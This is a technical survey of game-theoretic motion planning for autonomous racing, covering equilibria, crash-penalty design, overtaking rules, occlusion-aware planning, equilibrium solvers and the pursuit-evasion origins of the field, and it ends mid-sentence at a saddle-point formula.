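# Planning tactics and motion together against an opponent, and inferring the opponent's intent

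## The problem of choosing tactics and movements against an opponent

Competitive motion planning is a branch of robotics that studies how machines should move against an opponent. A robot race car, a racing drone or an unmanned aircraft in combat has to choose a tactic, such as attacking, blocking or waiting, and find a path it can physically follow at speed. The opponent does the same without revealing its plans, so the machine must also infer the opponent's intent from its movements. Most experiments use car racing, where the winner is clear and a crash is clearly a failure.

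The basic case is two race cars approaching a corner. The chasing car is a little faster and can try to pass on the inside, try to pass on the outside, or wait for the next straight. The leading car can move to block one side but not both. Each option is a tactic, a discrete choice made far less often than the steering decisions that carry it out. If the planner is for the chasing car, that car is the ego agent and the leading car is its opponent.

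A planner needs a description of the cars before it can choose anything. *SGTP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a recent planner for multi-car races, uses a typical one. A car's state consists of its two position coordinates, heading and speed, and the control input consists of acceleration and steering angle. The vehicle dynamics $f$ determine the next state from the present state and input, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. Applying $f$ repeatedly to a sequence of inputs produces a trajectory, which specifies the car's position and speed at each moment up to the planning horizon. Two trajectories can follow the same line through a corner but differ in timing, and arriving half a second earlier can decide which car gets the corner.

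Planners in this field rarely compute a whole race at once. A receding-horizon planner computes a few seconds of trajectory, the car drives the first part, and the planner starts again from the two cars' new positions. Engineers can also prepare a policy in advance, a rule that maps the car's observations directly to steering and acceleration. In game theory, a "strategy" is a player's complete rule of play, but *Bridging the Gap between Discrete Agent Strategies in Game Theory and Continuous Motion Planning* (Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for the rule that switches a car from one policy to another.

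### The corner as a game

The two cars are playing a dynamic game, in which both act repeatedly and the cost to each depends on what the other does. In *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames*, Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024) write the cost of car $i$ as a running cost plus a final cost. The running cost penalises jerky inputs, leaving the track, exceeding the tyres' grip and coming too close to the other car. The final cost is $-s_i + c\,s_j$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the distances the two cars have covered along the track by the end of the horizon. The weight $c$ sets how much car $i$ gains from holding the other back, so at $c = 0$ the leading car has no incentive to block.

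A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing* (Spica, Falanga and colleagues, 2018) scores each drone by its lead over the other at the end of the horizon, so the two scores always add up to zero. In a general-sum game, the scores don't have to add up to zero. The cost function of Rowold and colleagues makes the game general-sum because it penalizes both cars for a collision, so both benefit from avoiding one.

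A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which neither car gains by changing its own alone. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack at the corner succeeds eight times in ten on the inside if the leading car has left it open, four times in ten on an open outside, and never on a covered side. A pure strategy picks one option for certain, and here no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the leading car covers the inside, the chasing car should go outside, but then the leading car should cover the outside, which opens the inside again. Rowold and colleagues describe the same circular reasoning in a human driver trying to pass, and note that it can keep their algorithm from settling on an answer.

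The solution is a mixed strategy, in which each car chooses at random with set probabilities. With these numbers, the leading car covers the inside two-thirds of the time, and the chasing car attacks the inside one-third of the time. The pass then succeeds about 27% of the time, and neither car can do better by changing only its own probabilities. The chasing car attacks the inside, its stronger side, less often because the leading car usually guards it.

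If the leading car commits openly to one side and the chasing car can respond, the leading car's best choice is the inside, and the chasing car passes on the outside four times in ten. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the solution when one agent commits first and the other responds. Being predictable raises the leading car's chance of being passed by 13 percentage points. Spica and colleagues reject the Stackelberg model for racing because neither competitor knows the other's move in advance, and a planner that assumes its opponent has that knowledge may act too conservatively. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025), a survey, cites Stackelberg models of overtaking, where one car does seem to move first.

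Strategies can also be open-loop or feedback. In an open-loop strategy, a car fixes its whole sequence of inputs at the start of the corner, while in a feedback strategy it fixes a rule that gives an input for every state it might encounter. Both produce the same trajectory for a car alone on the track with no disturbances. The trajectories usually differ when two cars play a general-sum game, because a feedback strategy accounts for how a move now will change the opponent's later inputs. Rowold and colleagues show a case in which the leading car drifts aside and lets the other past in the open-loop solution, but in the feedback solution it blocks and the opponent brakes.

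### Why predicting first and planning second fails

A planner that forecasts the opponent's trajectory and then finds the best trajectory around it can fail because the opponent may react to the plan. Most automated driving systems work in this order, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), a study of planning for road vehicles. In the corner, the chasing car's planner forecasts that the leading car will hold its line and plans a pass through the gap on the inside. The leading car's driver or planner responds to the attack by closing the gap. The forecast was reasonable if the chasing car stayed where it was, but the attack made it wrong.

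In the notation of probability, *JPPD* (2026), a paper on avoiding moving obstacles, gives the shortcut as

$$p(\tau^{r}, \tau^{o} \mid c) \approx p(\tau^{r} \mid \hat{\tau}^{o}, c)\; p(\tau^{o} \mid c),$$

where $\tau^{r}$ is the robot's trajectory, $\tau^{o}$ the other agents' trajectories, $\hat{\tau}^{o}$ the forecast of them and $c$ the situation. The last factor does not contain the robot's own trajectory. Whatever the robot considers doing, the forecast stays the same.

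Planning around a fixed forecast of the opponent hurts a defending car too. Rowold and colleagues simulated a leading car with a top speed of 30 m/s on a straight, 50 metres ahead of an opponent doing 40 m/s. A planner that forecasts the opponent as driving straight on at constant speed predicts a collision and moves out of the way, although the opponent would have steered around it anyway. They ran 260 simulations for each pairing of planners. The opponent planned by simple forecast and had a collision penalty ten times the leading car's. When the leading car also planned by forecast, it delayed the overtake for 9.3 seconds on average, and the cars collided in 12.7% of runs. With an open-loop game solution, the average delay was 10.9 seconds and the collision rate was 0.4%; with a feedback solution, they were 14.4 seconds and 6.7%. When both cars had the same collision penalty, the game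 solutions gained the leading car barely half a second, but collisions still fell from 10.8% to 0.4%. In these tests, the game solutions reduced collisions under both penalty settings, but their competitive benefit depended on the opponent having the higher penalty. The tests also favour the game planner by giving it the opponent's exact cost weights.

A wrong model of the opponent can also lead to collisions when a car uses a game planner. In the same simulations, with equal penalties, an open-loop leading car facing a feedback opponent collided in 10.6% of runs, about as often as two cars that planned by forecast. Cars that used the same kind of solution did not collide, since each behaved as the other's model predicted.

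Spica and colleagues found a milder version of this in 900 simulated drone races, in which the faster drone always started behind the slower one. They raced their game planner against a planner that forecast its opponent would fly straight at full speed. When the game planner flew the slower drone, it kept its lead in the vast majority of races by moving sideways to block. When it flew the faster drone, it overtook in only about 30% of races. It modelled its opponent as another game planner, so it lost time moving sideways to get around blocks that never came.

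A team from the *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022), a competition for full-size driverless race cars, defends predicting first. It acknowledges that the ego car's plan changes what its opponents do, but argues that updating the forecast and plan frequently reduces the problem. Frequent updates do help, because a new forecast will show the leading car moving across soon after it starts to move. However, they do not help the chasing car choose an attack for the reaction it will provoke, as a feint requires.

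*A Gaussian Process Model for Opponent Prediction in Autonomous Racing* (2022) provides a stronger counterexample. Its statistical predictor learned from races in which opponents reacted and blocked. The chasing car braked less sharply with this predictor than with constant-velocity forecasts, a sign that it had anticipated the blocks. It also braked less sharply than with a game-theoretic predictor. The paper attributes this to the statistical predictor having learned the trajectory the opponent actually drives, while the game solver produced open-loop plans from which the opponent soon departed. A forecast can evidently be good enough when its training data include the opponent's reactions, though it would probably do worse against an opponent that reacts differently.

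Another fix is to forecast the other agents' motion separately for each trajectory that the ego agent considers. This brings their reactions back into the forecast, but *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) warns that such planners may become too aggressive because they implicitly assume everyone else will give way.

### Why tactics and steering are hard to join

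If the opponent's reaction matters, the natural step is to solve the game, but practical game solvers work best with a short list of actions, and a car needs smooth control. Even if a car chose only between left, right and straight on, twenty times a second for two seconds, it would have $3^{40}$ possible sequences, about 12 billion billion, without counting the opponent's. If it instead chose between inside, outside and waiting once a second, it would have nine sequences over the same two seconds.

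Control engineers, by contrast, have methods that handle the physics and limits of a real car. Model predictive control, which solves an optimisation over a receding horizon, is the dominant method in autonomous racing for this reason. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing* (2026) notes that these racing controllers mostly leave out interaction and defence. Under some assumptions, mathematicians can prove that games with continuous actions have equilibria, but, as Zheng and colleagues point out, such a proof does not provide a strategy that a car can use.

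Zheng and colleagues describe three common compromises. The crudest is to sort a car's controls into a few bins, such as full left, full right and straight. A game solver can then handle the problem, but the car loses precision and the abrupt switching often breaks machinery. The second is to train a policy that draws its steering from a continuous probability distribution. This should be smoother, but they say that in practice it tends to produce much the same controls as the bins. The third is to keep the motion continuous and write the contest as a differential game, in which differential equations govern how the state changes. This preserves the physics but ties the objective closely to the vehicle's equations and leaves a hard optimisation problem. With all three, an observer needs extra tools to infer what the car is trying to do. Zheng and colleagues instead play the game over whole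 policies, so that the discrete choice is between ways of driving and each policy still steers continuously.

The difficulty of the differential game depends on what counts as solving it. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, writes that no practical method exists for finding feedback strategies beyond three or four state dimensions, except in the special case of linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Two cars with four state variables each make eight dimensions. Current racing planners avoid this limit by looking for good replies from the present state over a short horizon, rather than the best strategy from every state. Speed is now less of an obstacle for this easier problem. Li and colleagues report a mean computing time of 0.095 seconds and have run their planner with up to ten agents.

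### Pursuit, evasion and the military agenda

The theory behind these problems began with the question of how to steer a missile towards an aircraft. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician, joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, in 1948. In recollections reprinted in MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, part of an online history of mathematics, he describes colleagues proposing one steering scheme after another, though somebody could always think of a manoeuvre that would defeat it. Isaacs saw that they couldn't answer the question without also asking "what optimal evasive scheme for the aircraft?"

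Isaacs's first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), already included both continuous motion and discrete moves, the two sides of the later difficulty. In one game, which has continuous motion, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty car park. In another, a police car that may not turn left chases a fugitive from corner to corner through a grid of streets. Colleagues called the work "Too hard" or "Not rigorous", and a journal rejected it. According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, the theory stayed in internal RAND papers until Isaacs published his book *Differential Games* in 1965. In the preface, reprinted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, he describes control theory as more or less the theory of one-player differential games. Predicting the opponent's actions first and then planning one's own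 turns a two-player game into a one-player game of this kind.

Isaacs also studied a marksman firing at a target that manoeuvres to spoil any prediction of where it will be. In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, another RAND paper, he concludes that the marksman has no optimal strategy, only an ideal one that every nearly optimal strategy resembles. *Aircraft Missile Avoidance* later applied his "game of two cars" to an aircraft dodging a missile. It calculates the region from which the missile can force a hit, once for a missile that plays optimally and once for a missile that follows a standard guidance rule. The two regions differ, so whether the aircraft is safe depends on which kind of missile it faces.

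The players in Isaacs's games know each other's aims, but military planners usually do not know their opponent's, and they started from that difficulty. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) combines three tasks that researchers had mostly studied separately: recognising an opponent's intent and plans, detecting deception, and forming a strategy that allows for countermoves. Kott and Ownby argue that game theory alone cannot do this, since a real enemy's most likely action may differ from its theoretically best one because of training, culture or psychology.

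Their main example is CADET, a program that expanded a US Army commander's outline into a battle plan of up to 500 actions, including enemy reactions and counteractions. In a blind comparison over five scenarios, nine officers gave its plans an average grade of 4.2 out of 10 and human staff plans 4.4, a difference well within the spread of the grades. CADET applied stored rules that paired each action with a reaction. It did not look ahead, although its plans seemed to anticipate enemy moves several steps in advance, and the judges never found that it neglected the enemy. It also could not reason about deception. RAID, a program that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2004, was meant to fill these gaps by updating predictions of enemy actions during the fighting and checking incoming information for signs of deceit.

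## Setting the payoffs, the rules and what each side can see

A planner's designers must first decide how much to reward winning, how heavily to penalize a collision, which car must avoid one, and what each car can observe. Changing any of these choices can change the best move at the same corner.

The goal of a race is to finish first, but a planning horizon of a few seconds usually ends before the finish. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, therefore score each car by its progress along the track at the end of the horizon. They note that progress is only a means to an end, since a car can sometimes do better by giving up some progress to stay in front. Zheng and colleagues, whose planner switches between ready-made driving policies, score a whole two-lap race. The winner receives its lead at the finish, the loser receives minus that lead,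 and both cars receive zero if there is a collision.

### What a crash should cost

Scoring a collision as zero gives a losing car an incentive to crash on purpose. A car about to lose by 3 metres scores −3 if it finishes and 0 if it crashes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the follower is 3 metres behind with one chance left to pass. If the attempt succeeds, the follower finishes 2 metres ahead, but there is a 30% chance of a crash. With a crash worth zero, the attempt has an expected value of

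$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 0 = 1.4,$$

against −3 for staying behind, so the follower attacks. If a crash costs each car 20, the attempt is worth

$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-20) = -4.6,$$

and the follower waits. For a crash cost $C$ and a crash probability $q$, the follower should attack when $2(1-q) - Cq > -3$, which means $q < 5/(2+C)$. When $C$ is zero, this holds for every possible $q$. When $C$ is 20, the follower accepts a risk of up to about 23%, and when $C$ is 100, up to about 5%. The designer who chooses the crash cost is therefore also choosing how boldly the car races.

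Once a crash scores −20 for both cars, the game is no longer zero-sum. If the follower attacks, the leader's expected score is $0.7 \times (-2) + 0.3 \times (-20) = -7.4$, and the two cars' expected scores add up to −12. No choice of crash scores can keep the game zero-sum and give both cars a reason to avoid contact. If the follower loses 20 in a crash, the leader must gain 20 for the game to stay zero-sum, so the leader benefits from being hit. With any zero-sum crash scores, one car does better by crashing than by accepting the result it expects, unless the crash and that result are worth exactly the same.

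A solution can guarantee less when the game is not zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, all equilibria give a player the same expected score, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will get at least that score on average, whatever the opponent does. A general-sum game can have several equilibria with different scores, and a car that follows one of them has no guaranteed score if the opponent follows another. Zheng and colleagues choose between policies by adapting counterfactual regret minimisation, and the standard proof that this method converges to a Nash equilibrium assumes a zero-sum game.

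### Which car has to avoid contact

A small example from Liniger and Lygeros shows how two equilibria can conflict. Two model cars, each 12 centimetres long, are on a short stretch of track, and each can choose between an upper and a middle line. (Each also has a third line, which leaves the track and scores −10.) The middle line is faster, but the cars collide if both take it. The scores are progress in metres, or −1 for a collision, with the leader's score first:

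| | Follower takes upper line | Follower takes middle line |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader takes upper line** | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| **Leader takes middle line** | 0.88, 0.81 | −1, −1 |

If the leader takes the middle line and the follower the upper one, neither gains by switching. The same is true if they swap lines. In both equilibria, one car gives up 5 centimetres to let the other have the faster line, but the scores don't determine which car that should be. If each car plays for the equilibrium that gives it the higher score, they collide.

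Liniger and Lygeros also define a version in which only the follower is penalized for a collision, which makes it responsible for avoiding contact. The leader's score in the bottom right cell then becomes 0.88, so the leader takes the middle line whatever the follower does, and the follower's best reply is the upper line. This is the only remaining equilibrium, and it was already an equilibrium when both cars were penalized. They prove that any collision-free pair of trajectories this procedure produces is also a Nash equilibrium and a Stackelberg equilibrium of the game in which both cars are penalized.

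The exact penalty hardly matters in this example if each car knows which line the other will take, because any negative number rules out the collision. It matters when a car is unsure. With a penalty of −1, the follower should try the middle line only if it estimates the chance of meeting the leader there at less than about 2.7%. Liniger and Lygeros assume that a competing car never benefits from causing a collision. Their scores satisfy this assumption, but a crash payoff of zero violates it for any car that expects to lose.

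Their last version adds a reward for being ahead at the end of the horizon, to encourage blocking. If the leader commits first, as in a Stackelberg game, it will choose a blocking trajectory whenever one exists. In a Nash equilibrium, the reward leads to blocking only in particular cases, probably because the leader's trajectory must be the best reply to the one the follower actually drives. If the follower stays behind, the leader can keep its place on the faster line and has no reason to block.

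### Writing overtaking rules into the planner

Organised racing has rules about who gives way. Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*, build a simplified version of these rules into a game between an attacker and a defender. With the thresholds they use in simulation, the rules are:

- The attacker gains right of way when it comes within two car lengths of the defender and is at least half a car width to one side. That side becomes the side of the pass.
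- The defender must then leave 1.5 car widths on that side. If there was less room than that when the attacker gained right of way, the defender must leave what there was.
- The attacker is responsible for avoiding contact throughout the manoeuvre.

The defender's duty depends on where the cars were when the gap between them fell below two car lengths, so the planner stores both positions at that moment and keeps them until the gap opens again. An attacker therefore has to pick a side early. If it closes up directly behind the defender and only then pulls out, it gains no right of way, because there is no sideways offset in the stored positions. A defender that was already close to the edge when the positions were stored only has to leave the little room that was there, which gives it a reason to cover that side beforehand.

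Prignoli and colleagues write the rules as constraints rather than costs. A planner can accept a penalty if the gain is large enough, but it cannot accept a trajectory that breaks a constraint. The difficulty is that the defender's duty switches on and off during the manoeuvre, and ordinary trajectory optimisers need constraints that change smoothly. The planner therefore uses a binary variable $\delta$, which equals 1 when the attacker has right of way on the left and 0 otherwise. The duty to leave room on the left becomes

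$$d_{\text{left}} \ge g - M(1-\delta),$$

where $d_{\text{left}}$ is the defender's distance from the left limit of the usable track, $g$ is the room it owes and $M$ is a very large number. When $\delta = 1$, the last term vanishes and the defender must stay at least $g$ from the limit. When $\delta = 0$, the right-hand side is so low that the constraint has no effect. A matching constraint covers the right.

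Binary variables also encode the attacker's duty to avoid contact. At every step of the plan, the attacker must be at least 1.5 car lengths ahead of or behind the defender, or at least 1.5 car widths to one side. To pass on the left, it must therefore have enough room sideways by the time it is less than 1.5 car lengths behind.

Binary variables make the optimisation much harder, because the solver has to search over combinations of on and off values as well as over steering and acceleration. Prignoli and colleagues replace the problem with a series of simpler approximations. They then update each car's plan in turn, in response to the other's, until neither plan changes or the planner reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

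The defender has no duty to avoid contact. Prignoli and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, since any pair of trajectories that meets the attacker's constraint is free of collisions. Adding the duty could also create equilibria in which the attacker forces the defender off its line by driving at it and relying on it to get out of the way.

*Predictive Motion Planning and Control for Autonomous Racing Under Regulations* (Prignoli, 2026), a doctoral thesis that develops this work, proves the more general result that any equilibrium of the game in which each car has only its own duties remains an equilibrium if both cars take on all the duties. The cars already meet every constraint at that equilibrium, so sharing the constraints removes some of each car's alternatives but leaves its chosen trajectory available, and that trajectory is still its best option. The reverse does not hold,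 because lifting a duty from a car may give it a better option that the duty had ruled out. With the model cars, for example, the outcome in which the leader gives way is an equilibrium only while the leader is also penalized for a collision.

Separate duties therefore remove some equilibria and never add any. This risks leaving none, and Prignoli and colleagues say that whether an equilibrium exists depends critically on how the rules are designed.

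### What an attacker gains by knowing the rules

Prignoli and colleagues tested the idea in 100 simulated races on the Modena circuit in Italy. The attacker started at a random point on the track, with the defender a fixed distance ahead. Both followed the same racing line, but the attacker's target speeds were based on higher acceleration limits. Each planned one second ahead. In one set of runs, the attacker expected the defender to obey the overtaking rules. In the other, its model of the defender left out the rules, which amounted to using a fixed forecast of the defender's path.

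The attacker that knew the rules completed 96% of its passes, compared with 29% for the attacker that did not. Most of the difference arose where the racing line crosses from one side of the track to the other. The attacker that did not know the rules predicted that the defender would follow the line across and close the gap, so it gave up the pass. The attacker that knew the rules correctly expected the defender to leave room.

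The result shows how much a correct belief about an opponent can help, but the defender was easy to pass. It always obeyed the rules, and the simulation gave it the attacker's planned trajectory for the whole horizon. It also had no incentive to block, because neither car's cost function includes the other car's position. Each car is penalized only for departing from its own target line, speed and controls. The 96% is therefore a success rate against a defender that tries to drive its normal lap and moves aside when required. A defender rewarded for staying ahead might use the time before the gap closes to cover the side where the attacker is trying to pass.

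Prignoli later made the planner fast enough to run on scaled cars, partly by adjusting the two plans to each other only once per update. In tests covering 21 laps by the defender, the attacker whose planner included the rules could complete passes on the inside that the other attacker abandoned. The fast and full versions of the planner sometimes produce different passes. In one simulated case, one version passed on the left and the other on the right because of small differences in the cars' positions and speeds just before the attack.

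Real competitions need more rules than these. Prignoli's team also raced a full-size car in the 2024 passing competition of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, where the organisers assigned the roles of attacker and defender and swapped them between attempts. The defender's speed limit rose each round until an attacker failed to pass. The attacker had to stay about 30 metres back until race control allowed it to overtake. The defender could not leave its racing line in reaction to the attacker, so it could not cover a side early. The attacker could not push the defender beyond the space it had to give.

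For this event, the team used a simpler planner that compared following, passing on the left and passing on the right. It made a forecast for each option, assuming the defender would obey the rules. In the final, the team's car passed a defender travelling at about 250 km/h. Prignoli warns that the method cannot guarantee safety if the opponent breaks the rules, and that the car then needs a separate guard against collisions. The rules let the attacker plan to use a smaller gap than it otherwise could, so a violation is most dangerous when the attacker is using such a gap.

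### When the cars cannot see each other

The simulated defender at Modena knew the attacker's plan a full second ahead, but two drivers on a road may not even be able to see each other. *Game-theoretic Occlusion-Aware Motion Planning* (Gupta and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) considers a car behind a slow truck on a two-way road. The driver wants to overtake, but the truck hides an oncoming car. Pulling out improves the view, so the car's movements affect what both drivers will know a moment later.

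An open-loop strategy suits the time when the drivers cannot see each other, and a feedback strategy suits the time when they can. Gupta and Fridovich-Keil combine the two in one game. If $x_t$ is the state of all the vehicles at time $t$, agent $i$ chooses its input by

$$u^i_t = \begin{cases} \gamma^i_t(x_t) & \text{when the agents can see each other,} \\ \gamma^i_t(x_{t_0}) & \text{when they cannot,} \end{cases}$$

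where $\gamma^i_t$ is the agent's strategy and $t_0$ is the moment the current blind period began. During a blind period, the agent works from old information and cannot react to anything the other does.

The solver works backwards from the last period, using the cost each agent can expect from a later period as the final cost of the period before it. A plan made while the truck blocks the view can therefore take into account that the drivers will soon see each other and be able to respond. The solution depends on when the truck blocks the view, which in turn depends on the trajectories the solver is trying to find. The solver therefore starts with a guess at the trajectories, works out the lines of sight, solves a simplified game and moves the trajectories a small step towards the solution. It repeats these steps until the trajectories settle. The computing time for each simplified game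 grows with the cube of the number of state variables, whereas the computing time of an earlier method for two adversaries grew exponentially.

Gupta and Fridovich-Keil compared three plans for overtaking the truck. The plan that assumed full view throughout was the most aggressive, and the plan that assumed no view was the most cautious. The combined plan fell in between, although the two cars were hidden from each other for only about 15% of the ten-second example they show. They say the full-view plan was so aggressive because it was always based on everyone's current position. Behind a real truck, that aggressiveness would be misplaced, because the plan depends on reactions from a driver who cannot yet see the car. The combined planner overtook successfully in all 75 runs, which began from random positions with the two cars hidden from each other.

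In another test, a stationary bus hid two cars from each other until they reached an intersection, where they would collide if neither changed speed. One car had a higher penalty for changing its speed, so the other accelerated and crossed first. As with the model race cars, the cost functions determined which car had to adapt.

These agents know more than real drivers whose view is blocked. Each knows how many others there are and where they were when the blind period began, even if the contest starts with them out of sight. A driver behind a truck usually needs to find out whether anything is coming at all, which these agents already know. The model also requires all the agents to lose sight of one another at the same time, so it cannot represent a car that sees its opponent without being seen.

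## Computing trajectories that answer the opponent's best reply

Once the designers have set the costs and constraints, the planner must find trajectories for both cars that are best replies to each other. Several families of algorithms can do this, some within milliseconds. Most return only one of several possible solutions, and the opponent may be following another.

### The trajectory game

Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, write the game in a form that many recent solvers share. Agent $i$ chooses its inputs $u^i$ over $T$ steps to solve

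$$\min_{u^i} \; \sum_{k=0}^{T} J^i_k(x_k, u^i_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^i_{k+1} = f(x^i_k, u^i_k), \quad h(x,u) \le 0.$$

The vector $x_k$ holds the states of all agents at step $k$, so one agent's cost can depend on where the others are. The dynamics $f$ involve only the agent's own state and inputs. The constraints $h$ cover the track limits and the minimum distance between cars.

A generalised Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the other agents' choices affect both which trajectories an agent's constraints allow and how well each trajectory meets its objective. In a local equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own trajectory slightly, but an agent might still gain from a large change, such as passing on the other side.

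A shared constraint can produce a range of equilibria. Suppose two cars side by side must stay 2 metres apart, and each tries to minimise the square of its distance from the centre of the track. If each is 1 metre from the centre, neither can get closer without breaking the constraint, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium if one car is on the centre line and the other is 2 metres away, as is every split in between. Zhang and Tsiotras follow a common convention and give a shared constraint the same Lagrange multiplier for every agent, where the multiplier is the rate at which the quantity an agent is minimising would fall if the constraint loosened. In this example, equal multipliers produce the even split, but an opponent whose planner chose a different split would be just as rational.

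### A pursuer and an evader

The solvers are easier to compare on a game with one decision each. A pursuer picks a position $x$ on a line and an evader picks a position $y$. The pursuer wants to be near the evader but pays for moving away from 0. The evader wants to be near 2 but gains from distance. Their costs are

$$J_P = (x-y)^2 + x^2, \qquad J_E = (y-2)^2 - 0.5\,(x-y)^2.$$

Setting the derivative of each cost to zero gives the best replies, $x = y/2$ for the pursuer and $y = 4 - x$ for the evader. Both equations hold only at $x = 4/3$, $y = 8/3$, which is the Nash equilibrium. The pursuer's cost there is 3.56 and the evader's is −0.44.

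If the evader commits first, it can count on the pursuer replying with $x = y/2$. The evader's cost becomes $(y-2)^2 - y^2/8$, which is lowest at $y = 16/7$, and the pursuer then picks $x = 8/7$. The evader's cost falls from −0.44 to −0.57 because it gains more from staying nearer its target than it loses from the smaller gap. The pursuer's cost also falls, to 2.61. Committing first hurt the leading car at the corner, where one side's gain was the other's loss, but here it helps both. The evader has to stick to its choice, even though it could lower its cost further by moving to 20/7 once the pursuer has settled at 8/7.

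### Taking turns to reply

Iterated best response holds one agent's trajectory fixed, optimises the other's, then swaps their roles and repeats. Starting from $y = 2$, the pursuer replies with $x = 1$ and the evader with $y = 3$, then $x = 1.5$, $y = 2.5$, $x = 1.25$, $y = 2.75$, and so on. The distance to the equilibrium halves each round.

If the process stops, each trajectory is a best reply to the other, so the result is an equilibrium, or a local one if the optimiser searches only nearby. But the process may never stop. For example, if the evader's weight on distance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its best reply becomes $y = 10 - 4x$ and the equilibrium moves to $x = 5/3$, $y = 10/3$. If the evader starts again from $y = 2$, its next positions are 6, −2 and 14, and each round takes both players further from the equilibrium.

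Even when the process stops, the starting guess can determine which equilibrium it reaches. In Liniger and Lygeros's game between two model cars, if the follower starts on the upper line, the leader takes the middle line, and neither car can then do better by changing its line alone. If the follower starts on the middle line, the leader takes the upper one, and the process stops at the other equilibrium.

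Blocking is a further difficulty. Rowold and colleagues use the final cost $-s_i + c\,s_j$, whose second term rewards blocking. Car $j$'s trajectory is fixed while car $i$ replans, so this term is constant and does not affect the reply. This helps explain why the leading car in their open-loop example drifted aside. Zhang and Tsiotras describe a sensitivity-enhanced version of the method that encourages agents to explore the constraints they share. Another team has used that version to race a full-size car against a simulated opponent.

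### Approximating the game with quadratic costs

Linear-quadratic methods replace the game with one that can be solved exactly. If the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, a solver can find the equilibrium of the last step, add the resulting costs to the step before, and repeat this back to the start. The pursuer and evader already have quadratic costs, so one backward pass solves their game.

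Racing needs repeated passes, as in Gupta and Fridovich-Keil's planner. Each pass approximates the dynamics and costs around the current guess at both trajectories, solves the approximate game, and moves the guess towards its solution. Rowold and colleagues used iLQGames, which works this way, and their leading car blocked when the algorithm ran in its feedback form.

The method requires smooth cost functions and can represent a collision only as a penalty. As Zhang and Tsiotras note, versions that strictly enforce a minimum distance are usually too slow for real-time control. The approximation is also accurate only near the current guess, so a solver that starts with a pass on the left rarely finds the pass on the right.

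### Solving both agents' conditions at once

At an equilibrium, every agent's optimality conditions hold at the same time, so a solver can solve them as one system. These Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions require that each agent's objective, plus its constraint terms weighted by Lagrange multipliers, has zero slope with respect to that agent's own inputs. They also require that the trajectories obey the dynamics and constraints, and that only constraints at their limit have nonzero multipliers. Newton's method linearizes this system at the current guess, solves the linear system, moves towards its solution and repeats.

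For the pursuer and evader, the conditions are $2x - y = 0$ and $x + y = 4$. Both are linear, so the method reaches the equilibrium in one step. With the weight at 0.8, the second condition becomes $4x + y = 10$, and the method still reaches the equilibrium in one step, although taking turns diverged.

The method can also return a point that is not an equilibrium. If the weight rises to 1.5, the conditions hold at $x = 4$, $y = 8$, where the evader's cost is 12. Moving one unit in either direction would reduce that cost to 11.5. The conditions only require the evader's cost to be flat, and here it is flat because it is at its highest. (With no limit on how far the evader can run, this version of the game has no equilibrium at all.)

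Zhang and Tsiotras try to steer the solver away from such false solutions. They split the matrix in each Newton step into a symmetric part, which describes the curvature of the costs, and an antisymmetric part, which reflects the conflict between agents. They then factor the symmetric part and make any negative entries in the diagonal factor positive, so the solver tends to move downhill. The factorization takes about $n^3/3$ operations for $n$ variables, compared with roughly $9n^3$ for a full eigenvalue calculation.

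The correction cannot remove every false solution, because strong conflict between agents can still keep the solver at one. For example, with an evader weight of 1.5, the corrected method still settles at $x = 4$, $y = 8$. The solver therefore also checks the curvature of each agent's cost separately and reports whether the answer passes. In simulated motorway merges with two to eight cars, the correction slightly reduced the number of runs that converged but increased the number of valid solutions. Both the share of runs that converged and the share that passed the check fell as the number of cars grew.

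Zhang and Tsiotras then raced six palm-sized cars, with a planner that took 120 milliseconds on average to find a solution. A simpler controller, running 100 times a second, made the cars follow the resulting trajectories. For a single car, engineers often start the solver from the previous plan, but in a race this could leave a car trying to squeeze through a closing gap when it could have gone around. The planner therefore ran two solvers in parallel, one starting from zero inputs and the other from a simulation in which the car ignored its rivals. One planner apparently computed the trajectories for all six cars, so they could not end up following different equilibria.

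Two other solvers have run on the same type of car. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) reports computing plans for four cars, typically in under 130 milliseconds, and *PDO-Split* (2026) reports computing plans for eight in under 200 milliseconds. *PDO-Split* took longer in simulated benchmarks, where the cars were closer together than they usually are on a track. Times measured over a whole race are therefore a poor estimate of how long the solver takes when cars are racing close together, which is when a plan is most needed.

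A solver's speed matters less if it often fails to converge. In two-car trials on a sharp corner of the Austin Formula 1 circuit, the established solver DG-SQP converged 72% of the time. The solver in *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) converged in every trial.

### Planning for the worst case

If the game is zero-sum, the ego agent need not worry about which equilibrium its opponent has chosen. The solution is a saddle point $(u^0, v^0)$, where

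$$J(u^0, v) \le J(u^0, v^0) \le J(u, v^0)$$

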